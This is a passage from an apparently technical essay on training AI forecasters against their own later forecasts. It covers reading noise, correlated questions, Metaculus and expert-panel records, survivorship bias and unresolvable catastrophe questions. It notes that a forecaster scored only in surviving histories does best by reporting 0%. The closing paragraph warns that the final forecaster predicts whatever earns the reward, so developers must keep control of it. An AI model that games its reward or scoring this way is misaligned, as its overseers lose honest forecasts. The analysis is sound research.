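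A noise level of 3 points is therefore a reasonable, slightly generous assumption, although forecasts near 0% have less room to vary. If each reading has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise from two readings adds 2σ² to the expected squared revision, or 0.0018 for 3 points. Real movement on a 10% question adds about 0.00025 over a month or 0.003 over a year, so the noise contribution is about seven times the real movement for readings a month apart, but smaller than the real movement for readings a year apart.

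| Time between readings | Real movement | Real share of observed movement, one run | Real share, average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.00025 | 12% | 58% |
| Three months | 0.00075 | 29% | 81% |
| One year | 0.003 | 62% | 94% |
| Five years | 0.015 | 89% | 99% |

A developer who trains each month's forecast toward a single reading of the next one is therefore training mostly on noise. Frequent readings do less harm when the goal is to measure drift over a year. Adding up the 12 monthly revisions cancels the noise in every reading between the first and the last, because each of those readings is added once and subtracted once. The noise in the first and last readings remains, and in the 5% example it raises the requirement from 2,280 question-years to about 4,900.

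The simplest remedy is to run the forecaster several times and average the results, as shown in the last column of the table. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the variance in a model's scores into a part from the choice of questions and a part from random sampling of answers. Averaging K answers to each question divides the second part by K and leaves the first unchanged. With ten runs, the noise falls from 3 points to 0.95, and the 5% example needs about 2,500 question-years. Averaging cannot remove a shift that affects every run, such as when a developer replaces the model between yearly readings.

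Noise also makes a rational forecaster appear to overreact, because a reading that happens to be too high is usually followed by a lower one. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* tested this by adding noise to the beliefs of a simulated rational agent. The agent's measured excess movement was 0.024 per step, close to the 0.025 that theory predicts. The correction relies on the fact that each reading ends one revision and begins the next, so its noise enters the two with opposite signs. For a rational forecaster, the product of consecutive revisions averages zero without noise and −σ² with it, where σ² is the variance of the noise. Multiplying the average product by −2 gives the amount to subtract. After this correction, the agent's excess movement was about −0.001, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

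The alternative is to read the forecast less often. Augenblick and Rabin did this with prices from the betting exchange Betfair, keeping only the first trade in each minute to remove trading noise. For stock prices, *How Often to Sample a Continuous-Time Process* (Aït-Sahalia, Mykland and Zhang, 2005) shows that an analyst who ignores the noise does best by sampling at moderate intervals, but does better still by modeling the noise and using all the data. For long-range forecasts, this favors taking several readings each time, estimating the noise from how much they differ, and keeping the whole record.

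### Why a thousand questions may count as three

News often affects many questions at once. Thirty forecasts of when AI will automate thirty different jobs would probably all move after the release of one unexpectedly strong model. If every pair of revisions has correlation ρ, then n questions give an average revision as precise as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. For 1,000 questions and a correlation of 0.3, this is about 3.3. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, however large n becomes.

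| Correlation between revisions | Independent questions that 1,000 are worth | Years to collect 2,280 independent question-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 230 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 686 |

The correlation of 0.3 is an illustration, and the right value depends on the set of questions. But even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in any one pair of questions, makes the task take about ten times as long. Adding years helps more than adding questions, because a rational forecaster's revisions in different years are uncorrelated.

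Questions can look varied and still depend on the same news. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) checked whether its automatically generated questions were trivial variations of one another. Among pairs on the same topic, it rated 70% completely different and only 2% quite similar. This check is good for detecting duplicates but does not measure correlation. Two different questions about nuclear inspections in Iran could both depend on the same round of talks.

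Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the 2024 US presidential election as an example of a shared cause. A forecaster working in September 2024 on questions about American politics in 2025 could do very well by answering as if one candidate were certain to win, if that candidate then won. The paper simplifies the problem to a series of coin tosses in which a hidden fair coin first decides whether every toss will have a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of heads. An honest forecaster, who does not know which, says 50% each time. In a long series, a forecaster who always says 2/3 will almost certainly get a better score than the honest one when the chance of heads is 2/3, which happens half the time.

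The tosses in this example have a correlation of 1/9, so a series of any length is worth at most nine independent tosses. A model trained on one long series would learn to predict 2/3 or 1/3, depending on the hidden coin, and that probability would be wrong for the next series half the time. To guard against this when testing, Paleka and colleagues recommend using several separate periods and moving the forecast date as well as the resolution date. Otherwise, the same election could still influence all the periods.

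Correlation also causes a problem during training. Training a model on the winner of an election gives it some information about who won the primaries, so a later training question about the primaries no longer tests its ability to forecast. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues point out that the model then learns to predict only a short way ahead, because it has already been trained on events up to just before each question.

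The same leak can occur with revisions. Suppose a surprising scientific report raises the forecasts on 200 related questions in one year. A model trained on 100 of those revisions has learned indirectly about the report. If a developer then asks it to forecast the other 100 questions as of the previous year, it may seem to have predicted their revisions. Holding out a random half of the questions would not reveal this, so the developer should hold out whole years.

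## How fast forecasts on long questions have moved in practice

If evidence arrived evenly over 30 years, a 10% forecast would move by about 5.5 percentage points in a typical year. Real forecasts on long questions have mostly moved less than that, with occasional large jumps. Records of such forecasts are sparse because few people have asked the same long question repeatedly and kept the answers. The largest collection comes from Metaculus, a public website that combines its users' answers into a community forecast.

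### Five thousand Metaculus questions

In March 2023, Metaculus had 5,335 questions outside its question groups, with an average of 27.6 years from publication to resolution. The community forecasts on these questions had an average movement of 0.0238, while uncertainty fell by an average of 0.0191.

| | All questions | Questions about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 5,335 | 199 |
| Already resolved | 2,337 | 50 |
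| Average time from publication to resolution | 27.6 years | 30.0 years |
| Average movement | 0.0238 | 0.0219 |
| Average fall in uncertainty | 0.0191 | 0.0144 |
| Movement in excess of the fall | 25% | 52% |

The movement figures cover only the second half of the time that each question had been open, since community forecasts are less reliable early on. The average question dated from around 2021, so that second half lasted about a year, and the movement of 0.0238 works out to roughly 0.02 a year. This is several times the 0.003 expected for the 10% question. Dividing 0.0238 by half of 27.6 years would give only 0.0017 a year, which is too low because most of those 27.6 years were still in the future. But almost half of the questions had already resolved, many of them within months, and these probably accounted for much of the movement, so the averages can't be used to calculate a rate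 for 30-year questions.

Some questions also ask for a date or a quantity instead of a probability, and the calculation rescales these answers to run from 0 to 1. For a rescaled date or quantity with expected value m, m(1 − m) is only an upper limit on the variance, so even a rational forecaster's movement need not match the fall in uncertainty on those questions.

The excess movement is also hard to interpret because a little noise in the readings could produce most of it. Each question has about 90 readings, so the second half contains roughly 45 revisions. If every reading contained independent noise of 0.7 percentage points, this would add 45 × 2 × 0.007² = 0.0044, nearly the whole excess of 0.0047. For the AI questions, noise of 0.9 points would be enough to produce the excess. A community forecast can easily change by that much when a few new people answer. Tests on individual questions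 mostly could not distinguish the forecasts from rational ones, but a test on a single question rarely can.

Pooling the questions helps because Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their test only when the movement of all forecasts in a dataset adds up to at least 3. Rational forecasters can fail the test when a dataset contains only tiny revisions. The total is about 127 for the full Metaculus set but only 4.4 for the AI questions, and many of the AI forecasts changed in response to the same news.

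### Shorter questions with better data

Short questions allow a cleaner comparison. Augenblick and Rabin examined forecasts by more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20% on average. People who moved their forecasts more than their peers did on one event also tended to do so on others, which suggests that excess movement is partly a personal habit.

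In Augenblick and Rabin's Betfair betting data, with the trading noise removed, movement and the fall in uncertainty were almost equal. Estimates from a computer program that calculated the chance of winning during baseball games moved slightly too little. So repeated forecasts don't always move too much. Excess movement may be more common among individuals than in busy markets, although geopolitical events and football matches also differ in many other ways.

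Forecasters who overreact to news, or give too little weight to what they believed before it, will move their forecasts too much. Those who underreact, or who interpret new evidence as support for their existing view, can move them too little.

On questions with low probabilities, excess movement can also come from a bad starting forecast. Suppose forecasters give each event in a group a 5% chance, 10% of the events happen, and the forecasters don't revise before learning the outcomes. Average movement is 0.1 × 0.95² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.0925, while uncertainty falls by only 0.0475. Movement is almost twice the fall in uncertainty even though nobody overreacted. A developer who finds excess movement on questions forecast at 10% should therefore check whether the forecasts tend to rise before concluding that the forecaster overreacts.

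### Overreaction to weak evidence

Long questions might produce more excess movement than short ones, because most news about a distant event is weak evidence of whether it will happen. Augenblick and colleagues tested how people respond to evidence of different strengths. In the simplest part of their experiment, 500 people started from a 50% chance that a statement was true and received one clue. Calculated correctly, the clue would raise that probability to a known figure, which the experimenters varied across 16 levels.

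People overreacted when the correct answer was below 60% and underreacted when it was above about 67%, with an estimated crossover at 64%. For the weakest clues, they reacted as if the evidence were twice as strong as it was. Earlier experiments had mostly found underreaction, but a survey of 21 such papers lists none that used clues weaker than 60%.

A simple formula fits these results. Measure the strength S of a piece of evidence by how far it should move the log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)]. The strength that people perceive is, on average,

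0.88 × S^0.76.

The formula gives a rough idea of what could happen on the 30-year question. If the only news in the first year is that the event hasn't happened, the forecast should fall from 10% to 9.7%. This evidence is very weak (S = 0.034), but the formula doubles it to 0.067, so the forecast falls to 9.4%. After ten such years the correct forecast is 6.9%, but a forecaster who made this mistake every year would be down to 4.9%. The experiment didn't test a decade of quiet years, so these figures only illustrate the possible size of the effect.

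They also show when a later forecast can correct an overreaction. If a forecast jumps from 10% to 14% on a minor news story and is usually back at 10% a year later, training on the later forecasts will reduce the jump. In the quiet-year example, the forecast doesn't return to its earlier level. Even allowing for the small chance that the event happens in the first year, next year's forecast averages 9.7%, so training would lower a correct forecast of 10%.

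Forecasters who overreact to daily news may not solve the problem by updating less often. In another part of the experiment, people who received several clues at once gave too little weight to the number of clues. Someone who reviews five years of news in one sitting might therefore underreact to it.

The study's prices from sports betting (more than 5 million bets) and S&P 500 options (more than 4 million daily prices) follow a similar pattern. Movement was greater than the fall in uncertainty early in a contract's life, and smaller or about equal near the end. For the options, uncertainty hardly fell from day to day until a few weeks before expiry, yet the implied probabilities kept going up and down. Option prices also reflect how much investors dislike risk, which complicates the comparison, and all these contracts were short. Still, much of the movement on a very long question is probably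 a reaction to news that should have changed the forecast little, and movement would then be a poor measure of how much the forecaster has learned.

### What a panel of experts changed in nine months

The best repeated measurements for long questions about AI come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Every month, 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers answer new forecasting questions. Sixty superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests, also answer them.

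In its first survey, in summer 2025, the panel forecast how important AI would be by 2040. It used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The panel answered the same question again in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Changes in membership cannot explain these increases, because the comparison covers the same people in both surveys.

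To compare this with the earlier calculations, we can use the yes-or-no forecast that AI would be at level 9 or above by 2040. The experts gave this a 32% chance in 2025 and a 35% chance in 2026 (24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10). The forecast therefore changed by 3 points, which is a movement (squared change) of 0.0009. These figures include everyone who answered, so a small part of the change could come from different people taking part. If uncertainty fell evenly until 2040, a forecast of 32% would typically move by about 10 points in nine months.

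Individual forecasts moved more than the average did. About 74% of the matched participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. The average squared revision per person must therefore be at least 0.26 squared levels, compared with 0.04 for the experts' average. Participants had all lived through the same nine months of AI news. Some may have had good reasons to draw opposite conclusions from it, but random variation in how people answer on a given day probably accounts for part of the difference.

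AI also advanced during this period. When the same 2026 survey opened on April 20, the best AI model could complete software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours, succeeding 80% of the time. The median expert predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. By May 8, a model had reached 3.1 hours. AI abilities can apparently change much faster than opinions about AI's importance in 2040. The slower change in opinion could be reasonable, since one test of software skills leaves many questions open about the next 14 years, or the panel could have been slow to react.

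Individual forecasts of when AI will reach human level have been less steady. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) tracks people who have published several forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In 2023 and 2024, they generally moved their dates earlier. In 2025, only Benjamin Todd did so, while others moved theirs later. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their forecast moved it earlier.

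These are forecasts of dates, so the reversals alone don't prove a mistake. The forecasters in the sample also weren't chosen at random, and their forecasts moved together. The post treats other people's revisions as a reason to update immediately, as temporal consistency requires of anyone who expects to make the same revisions later.

The pace of revision also slowed again for at least some of these forecasters. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose researchers had made some of these earlier reversals, moved its dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), although it had gathered better evidence and improved its model.

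### Two Millennium Prize Problems in ten weeks

Forecasts about mathematics have changed much faster. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, another. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

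On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, mostly by themselves. OpenAI checked the proof with Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Two organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day.

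Neither proof resolves the panel's question yet. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who worked on the panel, explains the question's wording in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. If AI only assisted, five specialists must also agree that its part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI."

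The Clay Mathematics Institute will consider a solution only after it has been published in a suitable outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (December 4, 2026), the institute calls the Riemann announcement of "enormous historic significance" but expects a long struggle before people understand the proof. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code, without a paper explaining it.

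The two-year wait affects how far the news should move each of the panel's forecasts. A solution announced in September 2026 cannot satisfy the Clay Institute before September 2028, so neither proof can resolve the 2027 question as yes. Under the wording that Mayland describes, that forecast should now be close to zero, a change of about 0.01. The 2030 forecast now depends mainly on how quickly the Clay Institute acts. The institute recognized the proof of the Poincaré conjecture seven years after publication, and a similar delay would miss the 2030 deadline but end several years before the 2040 one.

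For 2040, the main remaining risks are that the Clay Institute changes its rules or that the panel's organizers decide the question in an unexpected way. If a reasonable forecast is now 97%, going there from 60% in one step gives a movement of 0.37² = 0.137. A 60% forecast has an expected total movement of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 over its lifetime, or 0.016 a year if spread evenly from September 2025 to the end of 2040. The jump would therefore equal almost nine years of expected movement. A jump to 100% would give 0.16, or about ten years' worth.

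The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may account for little of the movement, because the Navier–Stokes announcement came first. If that announcement had already raised the forecast to 90%, it contributed 0.09, and the Riemann proof then added only 0.07² = 0.005. The total of 0.095 is less than a single jump would have produced, but it is still six years' worth of movement in one autumn. This calculation shows how a forecaster could have responded, and the panel's actual answers after September 2026 might be different.

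The effect also varies greatly among the experts. In 2025, a quarter of them put the chance by 2040 at 30% or less, and a quarter put it at 81% or more.

| Position among the experts | Forecast for 2040, made in 2025 | Lifetime movement that forecast implies | Movement in one jump to 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 10% | 0.09 | 0.757 |
| Lowest quarter | 30% | 0.21 | 0.449 |
| Median | 60% | 0.24 | 0.137 |
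| Highest quarter | 81% | 0.154 | 0.026 |
| Highest tenth | 95% | 0.048 | 0.0004 |

An expert who forecast 10% would see more than eight times the movement that the forecast implied for the whole life of the question. A well-calibrated forecaster would see this about one time in ten, so it is only weak evidence that 10% was a bad forecast. Some of the low forecasts came from people who had read the two-year rule and doubted that the formalities would finish in time, though this matters less for 2040 than for the earlier deadlines.

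### Before the jump

Forecasts on related questions had given little sign of what was coming. Metaculus' *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) stood at 40% in December 2024 and 38% in November 2025. Those two readings alone give a movement (squared change) of 0.0004 in almost a year.

A harder question required an AI to solve one of the problems independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) gave this a 39% chance before 2030, according to a copy of the page saved in January 2025. The forecast had fallen to 27% by August and was still 27% in June 2026, three months before OpenAI's announcement. The median date had meanwhile moved from December 2033 to December 2035. Only 14 to 18 people had answered, so a few of them joining or leaving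 could explain some of the change. But training an earlier forecast on these later ones would have lowered it shortly before AI solved two of the problems.

A year of small revisions is therefore poor evidence that a question will keep moving slowly. Suppose ten independent questions like the panel's each have a 10% chance per year of a jump with a movement of 0.16, and no other news. Their average yearly movement is 0.016, the same as if evidence arrived evenly. But in about 35% of years none of the ten would jump, and a developer who measured the rate in such a year would get zero.

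Correlation between questions makes this problem worse. The announcements in the autumn of 2026 were relevant to every question about AI and mathematics, and probably to many about AI research in general, so a set of such questions might have no large revisions for years and then several in one month. A developer estimating how much long forecasts move should report the largest revisions separately from the typical ones.

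A question's exact wording can also exclude events that are relevant to the forecast. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) summarizes the panel's survey of May and June 2026, in which the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. A forecaster might still have had good reason to raise the probability of a future restriction, but there would be no resolution to check that revision against.

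## Catastrophes and other questions that may never resolve

For many catastrophes, the only news in most years is that nothing has happened. In the running example, the event has a 10% chance of happening within 30 years, so the chance of 30 quiet years is 90%. Setting (1 − h)³⁰ = 0.9 gives a hazard, h, of 0.35%, which is the chance that the event happens in any one year if it hasn't happened already. After one quiet year, the forecast falls from 10.00% to 1 − 0.9^(29/30) = 9.68%.

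| First year | Probability | New forecast | Squared revision | Contribution to expected movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 99.65% | 9.68% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Event happens | 0.35% | 100% | 0.81 | 0.00284 |

The event has a 0.35% chance of occurring but accounts for 99.65% of the year's expected movement. These figures add up to 100% because, when a forecast can move to only two values, temporal consistency makes each value's share of the expected movement equal the probability of the other value.

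Almost everything there is to learn therefore comes from the rare cases in which the event happens. Among 1,000 independent questions of this kind, three or four events in the first year would account for nearly all the movement in the forecasts.

Economists call a similar difficulty the peso problem. Mexico had fixed the peso's value against the dollar for more than 20 years, yet Mexican bank deposits paid much more interest than American ones, as if investors were ignoring an easy profit. In 1976 Mexico let the peso float, and it fell 46%. The Philadelphia Fed, in *Understanding Asset Values* (2000), applies the term to any case in which a market looks flawed, but may not be, because its prices reflect an extreme possibility. *Peso Problems, Bubbles, and Risk in the Empirical Assessment of Exchange-Rate Behavior* builds a simple model in which rational traders make errors that look predictable.

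A forecaster who correctly gives a catastrophe a 10% chance of happening within 30 years, with equal risk each year, will look biased if it never happens. The forecast falls by 0.32 to 0.35 percentage points every year as the remaining time shrinks. A developer who tests these revisions for drift will wrongly conclude that the forecast started too high.

### When the event ends the record

That developer would at least have seen the event if it had happened. Some events destroy the record or the people who would keep it, so the only histories available for training are those in which no such event occurred.

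Even a proper score fails under these conditions. If the true risk is q and the forecaster reports p, it receives a Brier penalty only if the catastrophe doesn't happen, so its expected penalty is (1 − q)p². This is lowest at p = 0 whatever q is, so a forecaster that knew the risk was 10% would do best to report 0%. The log score has the same flaw.

Bootstrapping reaches the same answer in small steps. Suppose a developer has a large archive of surviving histories, with forecasts made at every distance from the deadline. The forecast with one year left has a target of zero, because no surviving history has a catastrophe before the deadline. The forecast with two years left has the one-year forecast as its target, and so on up to the 30-year forecast, whose target is 9.68%. If the developer fits every forecast fully to its target, each one takes the value of the forecast one year closer to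 the deadline. A second round of training, with the new forecasts as targets, lowers the 30-year forecast to 9.37%. After 15 rounds it is 5.1%, and after 30 it is zero. The developer gets no warning from the scores, because the penalties start out tiny and shrink to zero.

A year without the event lowers the forecast more for riskier questions. A 30-year forecast of 1% falls by 0.03 percentage points, a forecast of 10% by 0.32 and a forecast of 50% by 1.17. An archive containing only questions whose event hasn't happened therefore makes the most dangerous situations seem to improve fastest. In *Survival*, Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995) describe a related illusion in finance, where a dataset that includes only surviving securities shows a spurious relationship between their returns and their risk.

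Milder versions of this problem occur in ordinary training data. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that shuts down early in 2025. Journalists write less about it afterward, so a program that generates questions from news articles is unlikely to produce a question about its revenue later that year, and the correct answer, zero, will probably be missing from the training set.

### Adding back the missing branch

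The standard correction is to include the event in the target. Maystre and Russo, in *Temporally-Consistent Survival Analysis*, do this for data such as patient records, where the aim is to predict how long it will be until an event. Their method cuts each history into pairs of successive states. For the next step, the target is what actually happened. For later steps, it is the model's own prediction from the next state. Applied to the total risk over k years, the rule is

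f(k) = h + (1 − h) f(k − 1).

In the running example this gives 0.35% + 99.65% × 9.68% = 10%, so a correct forecast stays where it is.

Patient records include deaths, so the data supply h. They also include people who leave the study alive, whose histories are called censored but still count up to the point where they leave. *Deep End-to-End Survival Analysis with Temporal Consistency* (Vargas Vieyra and Frossard, 2024) uses the same rule to train neural networks, with a slowly updated copy of the network supplying the targets. Censoring doesn't bias the estimates if people leave for reasons unrelated to the event. But if the hospital destroyed the file of every patient who died, either method would estimate a death rate of zero.

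For a catastrophe that ends the record, the developer has to assume a value for h. The next table shows how a 30-year forecast that starts at 10% changes under different assumptions.

| Rounds of training | No correction | Assumed hazard 0.1% | Assumed hazard 0.35% | Assumed hazard 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 9.7% | 9.8% | 10% | 10.6% |
| 15 | 5.1% | 6.5% | 10% | 18.4% |
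| 30 | 0% | 3.0% | 10% | 26.0% |

By the last row, the original forecast has no influence. The correction extends an assumption about one year to 30 years, which is useful if there are good grounds for the assumption, but it can't show how large the risk is. Taking h from the forecaster's own one-year forecasts doesn't help either, because a forecaster that predicts a 1% hazard is just as consistent as one that predicts 0.1%.

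*Peso Problems in the Estimation of the C-CAPM* examines the same sort of correction in a standard model of how asset prices depend on consumption. It shows that if investors fear a disaster that doesn't occur in the sample, fitting the model to those quiet years gives implausible estimates of how much investors dislike risk. Correcting the fitted equations for the missing disaster removes the bias, but requires the economist to have a view about the disaster.

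A catastrophe that develops in stages gives a forecaster more to train on. Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, simulated a process that moves at most one position at a time along a row of 20, 40 or 80 positions. One task was to estimate the chance of reaching one end before the other, which could be extremely small. They found that temporal-difference learning could estimate this chance from histories far shorter than the typical wait for the event. For a fixed relative accuracy, the data it needed grew no faster than the cube of the number of positions, while training on outcomes needed exponentially more data.

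This worked because the short histories started evenly from all positions, including those next to the rare outcome. When they started from positions in proportion to how often the process naturally visits them, the error grew exponentially, and with 80 positions the method usually gave no estimate. Real history resembles this second case because the world spends little time close to catastrophe.

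The final step also goes unrecorded if nobody survives it. Suppose there is a 3.5% chance of a serious crisis each year, and one crisis in ten becomes a catastrophe. The developer could eventually estimate the 3.5% from data, but would still have to assume the one in ten.

### How much a quiet past proves

Researchers on natural disasters have argued about a version of this problem since at least 2010. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the historical record makes the worst disasters look too rare, because nobody can find a past disaster that would have prevented their own existence. In their simplest model, a disaster happens in a given period with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. For people who exist afterward, the probability that their past contains the disaster is

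PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, the chance estimated from the record is 1/11. The true chance is 5.5 times as large, and this ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. The proposed remedy is to look for evidence outside the record, such as using surveys of near-Earth asteroids as well as counts of old craters to estimate the risk of impacts.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the factor of 5.5 applies only to what survivors should expect to see if they already know that P is 0.5. Survivors who see disasters in 1/11 of past periods need to infer P, and their own survival is evidence that P is low. A record of one disaster in 11 periods, which humanity survived, is about 72 times as likely if P is 1/11 as if P is 1/2. Thomas shows that this evidence from survival cancels the upward correction for survivors having seen fewer disasters, so the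 observed frequency is a reasonable estimate of P. A forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also concludes that the simple estimate is probably fine, though its author suspects the argument may be missing something.

Thomas's argument seems right for a single history that we did not select. As Thomas expects, readers can still dispute its premise that people should reason about chances in the ordinary way even when the outcome affects how many people ever exist.

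A training archive can be different because someone chooses what goes into it. Thomas imagines a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet. It would be good evidence if the researcher had picked the ten at random when they were young and all had reached 100. Likewise, 1,000 questions about catastrophes are informative even if no catastrophe occurs, provided the developer listed them in advance and followed them all to the end, rather than collecting them afterward from surviving records.

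If an archive keeps a known fraction of the histories in which the event happened, the developer can correct for the loss. Suppose it keeps all the quiet years but only one in ten of the years with an event. The formula from *Anthropic Shadow* then gives an apparent hazard of 0.035% instead of 0.35%, and the trained 30-year forecast settles near 1%. Writing g for the apparent hazard and Q for the fraction kept, the true hazard is

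g / [Q + (1 − Q)g].

When Q is zero, g is zero as well, and the formula becomes 0/0.

Even when a record without catastrophes is real evidence, it is often weak evidence. If a forecaster assigns equal probability to a 30-year risk of 20% and a risk of zero, its forecast is 10%. After 30 years without a catastrophe, the probability it assigns to the 20% figure should fall only from 50% to 44%, and its forecast for the next 30 years should be 8.9%. Uncorrected training on survivors would have taken that forecast to zero. To reject an annual hazard of 0.35% at the usual 95% level, a developer would need about 850 independent question-years without a catastrophe, from a list of questions chosen in advance, but a risk to the whole world supplies only one question-year per year.

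### Agreement without an anchor

An anchor is an observed outcome that ends a chain of forecasts and allows them to be checked against what happened. Without one, comparing successive forecasts cannot show whether a forecaster that always gives 10% is better or worse than one that always gives 60%, because the two are equally consistent.

Knowing the correct hazard for every year doesn't settle the matter either. Applying the rule for f(k) 30 times gives

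f(30) = 1 − 0.9 × [1 − f(0)],

where f(0) is the forecast at the deadline if nobody has seen the event. For an asteroid impact, f(0) is obviously zero. But suppose the question is whether any government will secretly build a banned weapon, and 0.35% is the yearly chance of its coming to light. With f(0) at 5%, today's forecast is 14.5%. With f(0) at 50%, it is 55%. Both chains are perfectly consistent, and both use the right hazard.

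An anchor must also be able to come out as either "yes" or "no". If the world reaches the deadline intact, the observed outcome is always "no", which pulled every forecast to zero in the archive of survivors.

Agreement between different forecasters has the same weakness. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring for questions that will take decades to resolve. Highly accurate forecasters would be split at random into separate teams, and each team would predict the other's median forecast. The teams would learn their scores within days. On questions that can be checked, such predictions are often as accurate as direct forecasts of the outcome.

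Ideally, each team does best by working out the right answer, because it expects the other team to do the same. But two teams that both said 10% out of habit would also get perfect scores. Karger and colleagues use ground rules to discourage collusion and lazy guessing, and they warn that teams may agree only because they share misconceptions. The method can reward careful thought quickly, but catching a mistake that everyone makes still requires a real outcome.

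### Late, disputed, unrecorded and unobservable outcomes

If an outcome is merely late, waiting solves the problem. Training too early, on only the questions that have already resolved, can create a different one. Paleka and colleagues examined a dataset of questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One was whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. It could not have resolved "no" before 2036, so its presence in the dataset revealed that the answer was "yes". At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early in this way, and in another dataset at least 10% were trivial to forecast for the same reason.

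The effect is the reverse of survivorship. If a developer follows 1,000 independent questions like the running example for five years, about 17 will resolve, all as "yes". Training only on those would push the forecast toward 100%. Paleka and colleagues advise using a question only if every possible answer could be checked by the time of the test, which for a 30-year question means waiting the full term. Survival analysis is faster because it also counts the open questions. In this example, 17 events in about 4,965 question-years would give a hazard of about 0.35% a year. If the hazard stayed the same for the next 25 years, this would recover the 10% forecast to within about a quarter of its value.

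Outcomes are disputed when the facts exist but people can't agree on what they imply, or can't find them. Proving that something didn't happen is often the hard part. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* points out that everyone would hear about a US attack on Greenland, so an absence of news is enough to answer "no". More evidence is needed to tell whether the US Treasury added at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list under a particular order, a question that AI agents built on Gemini 3 Pro answered incorrectly.

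Suppose that whoever resolves the questions misses a fraction a of real events and wrongly counts a fraction b of non-events. A forecaster trained on these answers learns

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

instead of p. If a is 20% and b is zero, a 10% forecast becomes 8%. If a is zero and b is only 5%, it becomes 14.5%. False alarms matter more for unlikely events because there are so many more chances to make them. Better wording and a named judge reduce both errors, but the forecaster is still learning to predict the judge.

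If a catastrophe would leave nobody to record it, a question about it can't resolve "yes", however carefully the question is worded. A developer can instead ask about a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, which would leave survivors and probably records. The developer then needs a separate estimate of how likely such a disaster is to lead to extinction.

Forecasts of a policy's effect are also difficult to resolve. Karger and colleagues want forecasters to estimate how much a policy would reduce a risk if governments adopted it immediately and nothing else changed, but they say such claims "can never be objectively resolved." Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 8% with a treaty and 12% without it, a reduction of 4 points. If governments sign the treaty, the 8% forecast may eventually be scored against an outcome, but the 12% forecast can't be. The forecaster could have said 9% or 40%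 for the world without the treaty and received the same score.

A randomized trial can estimate the average effect of a policy that many cities or companies could adopt separately, even though nobody can observe the same city both with and without the policy. A worldwide treaty cannot be tested this way. Comparing years with and without a treaty is a poor substitute, because governments may sign treaties when the danger is unusually high.

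### Who controls the final reward

Even an outcome that everyone can observe ties a chain of forecasts to what happened only if the developers still decide how to reward it. The last forecaster predicts whatever will earn the final reward, and that prediction shapes every earlier forecast. Arun therefore warns that recursive forecasting requires developers to keep control of the reward until the final one is given.

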